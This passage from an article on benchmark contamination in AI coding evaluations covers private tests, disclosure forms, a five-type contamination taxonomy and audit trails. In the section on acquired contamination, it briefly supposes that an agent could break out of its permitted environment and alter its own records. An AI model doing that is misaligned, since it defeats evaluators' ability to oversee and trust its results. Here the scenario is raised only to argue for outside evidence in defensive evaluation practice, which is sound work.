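- The scheme suits HumanEval, where the model reads a question once and answers it. It does not suit ALFWorld or WebShop, where each action changes what the model sees next, and SWE-bench tasks have the same difficulty.
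- It works only for Transformers, and only for someone who can load a cache into the model. Outsiders normally can't do this with a closed model, so its developer would have to run the test.
- Attackers have recovered text from caches. The known attacks work much less well on many newer models, and the builder could add noise or disguise the numbers.

The second condition also seems to conflict with the first. If a model behaves as though it had read the question, it may also be able to repeat it when asked. The package also doesn't rule out deliberate training. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that fine-tuning needs the whole text, but a developer could keep the cached numbers fixed and train the model to produce the published answer from them. The scheme would therefore protect mainly against accidental contamination, which would still be useful because plain copies of HumanEval are common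 on GitHub.

### The case against private tests

Keeping a test secret protects it best, but outsiders then have to trust its owner. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of this arrangement, calls organisations that hide some or all of how they assess models "private evaluators", and gives Scale as an example.

Keeping a test secret can hide its faults. OpenAI and others found the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro because they could inspect its public part. The held-out and commercial tasks came from the same company and a similar process, so they probably have similar faults, but outsiders cannot check. A test's owner can address this by publishing its design and a few sample tasks, letting independent reviewers read the rest in confidence, and releasing the whole set once it is no longer in use. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that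 no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, including the results of audits and checks for leaks. The owner of a private test could publish much of that without revealing the tasks.

The owner may also have a stake in the results. Scale sells services to AI developers, and in 2025 Meta bought 49% of the company. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 leads both of Scale's SWE-bench Pro leaderboards. This is not evidence that Scale favoured Meta, and anyone can check the public score by rerunning that part of the test, but nobody outside Scale can rerun the commercial part. An organisation with no financial tie to the developers could run the test instead, which would partly address the problem, but it would still need money and access to the models.

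Running a private test on a closed model also exposes it, because the provider receives the problems as user requests. Those requests can end up in training data, just as HumanEval problems can, and the risk grows with each run. In an agent test, the provider also receives any private code the model opens, though the evaluator can keep the hidden tests and gold patches private.

By default, Scale AI's private leaderboards accept a developer's models only the first time any of them is tested on the problems, because that test could expose the problems to the developer. Scale makes exceptions for some major launches where it considers the risk low, and it shows those results in grey with a warning. The rule is hard to follow when new models appear every few months. SWE-bench Pro's commercial leaderboard lists GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so OpenAI's servers had handled the problems before GPT-5.4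 was tested.

Contracts can forbid a provider from storing the problems or training on them, but an outsider can't easily confirm that the provider complies. Al-Lawati and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement called TRUCE, in which the test's owner hosts the model, or the test is run on the model in a secure computing environment that neither side can read. This works well for open-weight models, which an evaluator can also run on its own computers, but companies with closed models are often unwilling to hand over the weights. Relying on one evaluator also limits how often developers can test, and any fees are hardest for small open-source projects to afford.

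These costs help explain why private tests are often small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a September 2026 test on code that the company licensed from real businesses. One task is to correct the taxes on invoices for customers with different rules. The company ran each of eight combinations of model and harness eight times on each of ten tasks, for 640 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, the same three models score between 95% and 99%.

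Contamination may not explain that difference, because the Real-SWE tasks involve several connected services and have deliberately brief instructions. The ranking is also uncertain. Each model made 80 runs across ten tasks. If every run had been on a different task, a score of 38.8% would have a standard error of 5.4 points. If a model either always solved a given task or always failed it, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be 15 points. The true standard error is between these two figures, so Fable 5.1's 5-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is very weak evidence that it is the better model. Adding tasks would reduce this uncertainty far more than repeating the same ten, but the company would have to license, prepare and protect each new task.

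## What to publish with a score

Readers need the same information about a score from a private test as about one from HumanEval: which version of the model was tested, what help it had, and whether its training data included the problems. The evaluator can usually provide at least the first two.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version, test date and end of training | To see whether the problems were public before training ended |
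| Harness and permitted tools | To compare scores, and to see whether the agent could look up answers |
| Number of attempts | To tell pass@1 from the best of several tries |
| Contamination checks | To know which data the evaluator searched, how, and what turned up |
| Full and clean-subset scores, with intervals | To see how much depends on exposed problems, and how much could be chance |
| Known faulty tasks | To rescore the model without them |

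The harness can affect a score as much as the model does. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it also revised Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym, a security benchmark, from 66.6 to 73.8 because it had changed its harness settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports a smaller gain on CyberGym, 2.8 points, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

Companies often publish scores with few details about how they were obtained. When Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released models in the first week of September 2026, the published scores put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 at agentic coding, with Claude Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, doubted that ranking and complained that companies say very little about their harnesses, prompts, tools and sampling. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) describes similar gaps in the records across 254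 public SWE-bench submissions. It also found that none of 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified differed by more than chance could explain.

An evaluator can check a setup by reproducing a known result. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, documents the hardware and describes how staff first reproduced OpenAI's published GPT-5.4 scores in OpenAI's harness.

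### Five types of contamination

The statement "We checked for contamination" can mean many things. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) divides contamination into five types, ordered so that the usual remedy for each leaves the next in place. It defines contamination as any information about the answers that reaches a model other than through the ability being tested, which includes answer lookup as well as exposure in training.

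| Type | What reaches the model | What prevents it | What does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The problem itself, in any wording | Keeping the problems out of training | |
| Derivative | The material from which someone wrote the problem | Tracing sources, or writing problems that combine several | Keeping the problems private |
| Temporal | The later event that settled the answer | Using questions still unsettled when training ended | Tracing sources, since they predate the event |
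| Distributional | The general pattern of the problems | Altering the problems or generating fresh ones | Writing new problems on an old pattern |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | Isolating the agent and reading its records | Any control on training data |

Scale keeps the tasks in SWE-bench Pro's held-out part private, but the fixes are on GitHub, so derivative contamination is possible. Temporal contamination occurs, for example, when a test asks a model to use only old evidence to identify the gene that causes a disease, but the model's training data already includes the discovery. Distributional contamination can show up when a model solves new word problems but fails once someone renames the people, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant clause.

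Angulo and colleagues claim that a private test set prevents only direct contamination. They are right that secrecy doesn't solve the whole problem, but the claim is slightly too strong. If an answer exists only in the owner's files, an agent can't find it on the web either. A test built from private code, like SWE-bench Pro's commercial part, also prevents most derivative contamination, though this is because the source code is private, not because the tasks are hidden.

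Acquired contamination depends on what one model did in one run, so a benchmark's makers can't rule it out for later users. Whoever runs the test has to report on it. Angulo and colleagues do not accept an instruction in the prompt as a control, because it works only if the system being tested follows it.

### A form that accepts "unknown"

Angulo and colleagues propose a form with four fields to accompany each published score.

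| Field | What the evaluator enters |
|---|---|
| Strata | Scores for separate groups of problems, with the size and interval for each |
| Elicitation budget | Harness and version, computing budget, number of attempts, and how the attempts produced one result |
| Contamination controls | "Controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable" for each of the five types |
| Regeneration | Whether a published procedure lets others generate fresh problems |

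"Unknown" is a valid entry because an outsider can't search a closed model's training data, and requiring certainty would penalise honest evaluators. The evaluator should say whether nobody outside the developer could know, nobody checked, or the information is confidential. Evaluators can test for distributional contamination by altering problems, and for acquired contamination by reading their own records, so an "unknown" for either type usually means nobody checked.

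*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) applies a similar rule. The audit ran 40 web searches for 20 tasks from a small version of SWE-bench Verified and treated each hit only as a lead until someone had checked the original source. It recorded "unknown" where evidence was missing.

For acquired contamination, the form requires an evaluator who tests an agent to have evidence from outside the run that the agent stayed within its permitted environment, because an agent that broke out could also alter its own records. The entry in the paper's sample record is "controlled", based on a blocked network and reviewed transcripts. Under the form's rule it should be "unknown", and the accompanying checking software flags the error.

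Readers can easily see from the form when a check is missing, but they can't tell when an entry is false, because evaluators fill in the form themselves. It also has no field for grading faults, so it would not have revealed the broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro.

### What evaluators disclose now

Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents (12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 third-party reports) to see how much of this information evaluators already publish. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each document and recorded whether the document reported each item fully, partly or not at all. One of the researchers settled the disagreements. The disclosure rates cover the 38 documents left after exclusions, except that the row for acquired contamination covers only the 21 in which the model could reach something outside itself.

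| Item | Fully reported | Reported at least in part | Agreement between coders (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% | 58% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 0.10 |
| Direct contamination | 5% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Derivative contamination | 0% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Temporal contamination | 8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Distributional contamination | 8% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Acquired contamination | 5% | 38% | 0.24 |
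| Regeneration | 11% | 50% | 0.35 |

No document addressed all five types, and none of the 12 system cards fully reported any of the eight items. The coders checked only what was reported about the first score, so a company got no credit for documenting a later test thoroughly. The rates therefore describe typical practice rather than the best available.

The last column shows how far two readers applied the categories in the same way. Cohen's kappa corrects their agreement for chance:

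κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Averaged over the eight items, with partial credit for near misses, observed agreement was 0.759 and chance agreement was 0.693. That gives a κ of (0.759 − 0.693) / (1 − 0.693), or about 0.21. When one coder recoded some documents, the two rounds had a κ of 0.84, so that coder was fairly consistent but differed from the other coder.

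κ can be low even when coders agree on most documents. The coders gave the same code for derivative contamination in 79% of documents, but almost every code was "absent", so chance alone would produce about as much agreement. The disagreement over acquired contamination was more serious, because in 10 of 18 disputed cases the coders differed over whether the category applied. Depending on how one resolves the disputes, the rate of full reporting could be from 0 to 45% for acquired contamination and from 14 to 51% for strata. The general finding that few documents report contamination checks in full is more reliable than the exact percentages.

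### The case for an audit trail

Under Ganhotra's rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", each score would come with a record of the faults that the form leaves out. The record would cover how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, any steps taken to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, it would include both scores.

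Ganhotra bases the argument on how buyers use scores. A survey of 100 chief information officers found that outside benchmark results had become a routine part of choosing a model. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model. Nobody tells the director that the model may have memorized some fixes, or that OpenAI has stopped recommending the benchmark.

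Ganhotra also criticises OpenAI for publishing the results of its SWE-bench audits without a label for each task, so outsiders can't use its findings to exclude the 82 flawed problems and rescore a model on SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* cites an audit in which removing faulty tasks changed the rankings and raised the average Verified score by 9.9%.

Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a tool that finds some unstated requirements: names, file paths and exact messages that tests require but instructions omit. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of 98 graded development steps had a test that depended on a name or path an agent could not have inferred. Parts of the code with such a hidden requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests left the overall ranking much the same, but the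 hidden requirements favoured agents that reproduced the original project's names.

A detailed audit trail could itself cause contamination. If an auditor publishes the function name missing from each task's instructions, later models can train on the list. The auditor could instead publish only the task numbers, or add the missing names to the instructions so that every model receives them.

### Two companies' notes on memorization

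Developers already attach brief warnings to some scores. In the results table for GPT-5.5, OpenAI puts an asterisk beside SWE-bench Pro, with a note that labs have seen evidence of memorization on this test. In the note, OpenAI doesn't say which models showed it, how many tasks it affected or what the score would be without those tasks. The main text of the announcement gives GPT-5.5's score of 58.6% without the warning.

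The warning applies to every model in that row, including Claude Opus 4.7, which led with 64.3%. A reader can't tell whether memorization helped Opus more, helped GPT-5.5 more or made no difference to the gap. GPT-5.5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 would mean little even without memorization, because the margin of error from sampling alone is about 5 points for the difference.

Anthropic's note on Opus 4.7 is more useful. Its memorization screens, which compare a model's patches with the gold patches, flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. Anthropic says the new model's margin over Opus 4.6 "holds" without those problems. But the note doesn't give scores for the remaining problems, so "holds" could mean that the margin stayed the same or shrank but remained positive. The comparison is also only with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't support Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.4 or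 Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The same footnotes show that fuller reporting is practical. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic names the harness, says it turned off the model's extended reasoning, describes the computing resources and reports an average of five attempts per task.

### Scores on undisclosed internal tests

Companies also report results on tests that outsiders can't inspect. In its announcement, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI says only that the tasks are long coding jobs that would take a person an estimated median of 20 hours. It doesn't say how many tasks there are or give results for other companies' models.

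Readers can't calculate a margin of error without the number of tasks. The 4.6-point gain could easily be chance if there were 100 tasks, because its standard error would be 6.4 points, but it would almost certainly be real if there were 2,000, which would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points.

Customers' test results can be equally unclear. Anthropic's announcement quotes one customer saying that Opus 4.7 "lifted resolution by 13%" over Opus 4.6 on a 93-task coding benchmark. If Opus 4.6 had solved half of the tasks, Opus 4.7 could have solved about 12 more (a gain of 13 percentage points) or about 6 more (a relative gain of 13%).

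An internal test can still help a company track its progress, and secrecy reduces the risk of direct contamination. But using the test to choose between training methods or model versions would inflate the score, just as choosing a checkpoint by its HumanEval score does. Ganhotra wants internal tests to meet the same standard as public ones. Without revealing any tasks, a company could state how many there are, where they came from, how it checked the grading and how it used the test during development.

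### A HumanEval report, before and after

Suppose a developer publishes this sentence about an invented model:

> Larch-8B scores 92% on HumanEval.

A fuller report might look like this. All the numbers are invented, and the margins are 95% margins.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Version of 2 March 2026, tested on 9 March; training ended in December 2025 |
| Harness and tools | Public script, version 1.3; no tools, files or web access |
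| Attempts | One per problem |
| Full score | 151 of 164 (92.1% ± 4.1) |
| Problems with a match in the fine-tuning data | 90 of 90 (100%) |
| Clean subset | 61 of 74 (82.4% ± 8.7) |
| New, unpublished exercises | 111 of 150 (74.0% ± 7.0) |
| Check on difficulty | A model trained before HumanEval existed scores 28.7% on HumanEval and 28.0% on the new exercises |
| Known faulty tasks | Four, listed by number; 148 of 160 (92.5%) without them |
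| Direct contamination | Not controlled; nobody searched the pretraining data |
| Derivative contamination | Unknown, not assessed |
| Temporal contamination | Not applicable, because no later event settles the answers |
| Distributional contamination | Unknown, not assessed |
| Acquired contamination | Not applicable, because the model had no access to anything outside itself |
| Regeneration | Fixed public problems; no procedure for generating more |

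A buyer can conclude from the single sentence only that the model produced working answers to most of HumanEval under some conditions. With the table, the buyer can expect it to solve about three-quarters of new exercises of this kind. If a rival scores 85% on HumanEval and 80% on the same new exercises, Larch-8B's 92% on HumanEval is no reason to prefer it. The rival's 6-point lead on the new exercises could be due to chance, so the buyer should try both models on the company's own work. Neither version of the report shows whether Larch-8B can repair a large software project.

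A researcher can repeat the test and estimate the inflation from the table, but not from the single sentence. The gap between HumanEval and the new exercises is 18 points, with a margin of error of about 8. Exposure probably explains much of the gap, since the older model scored about the same on both sets, but its scores are too uncertain to rule out that one set is harder by several points. The perfect score on matched problems is consistent with exposure, but those problems may also have been easier. Even the clean-subset score of 82.4% may be too high, because the pretraining data could contain some of those 74 problems.
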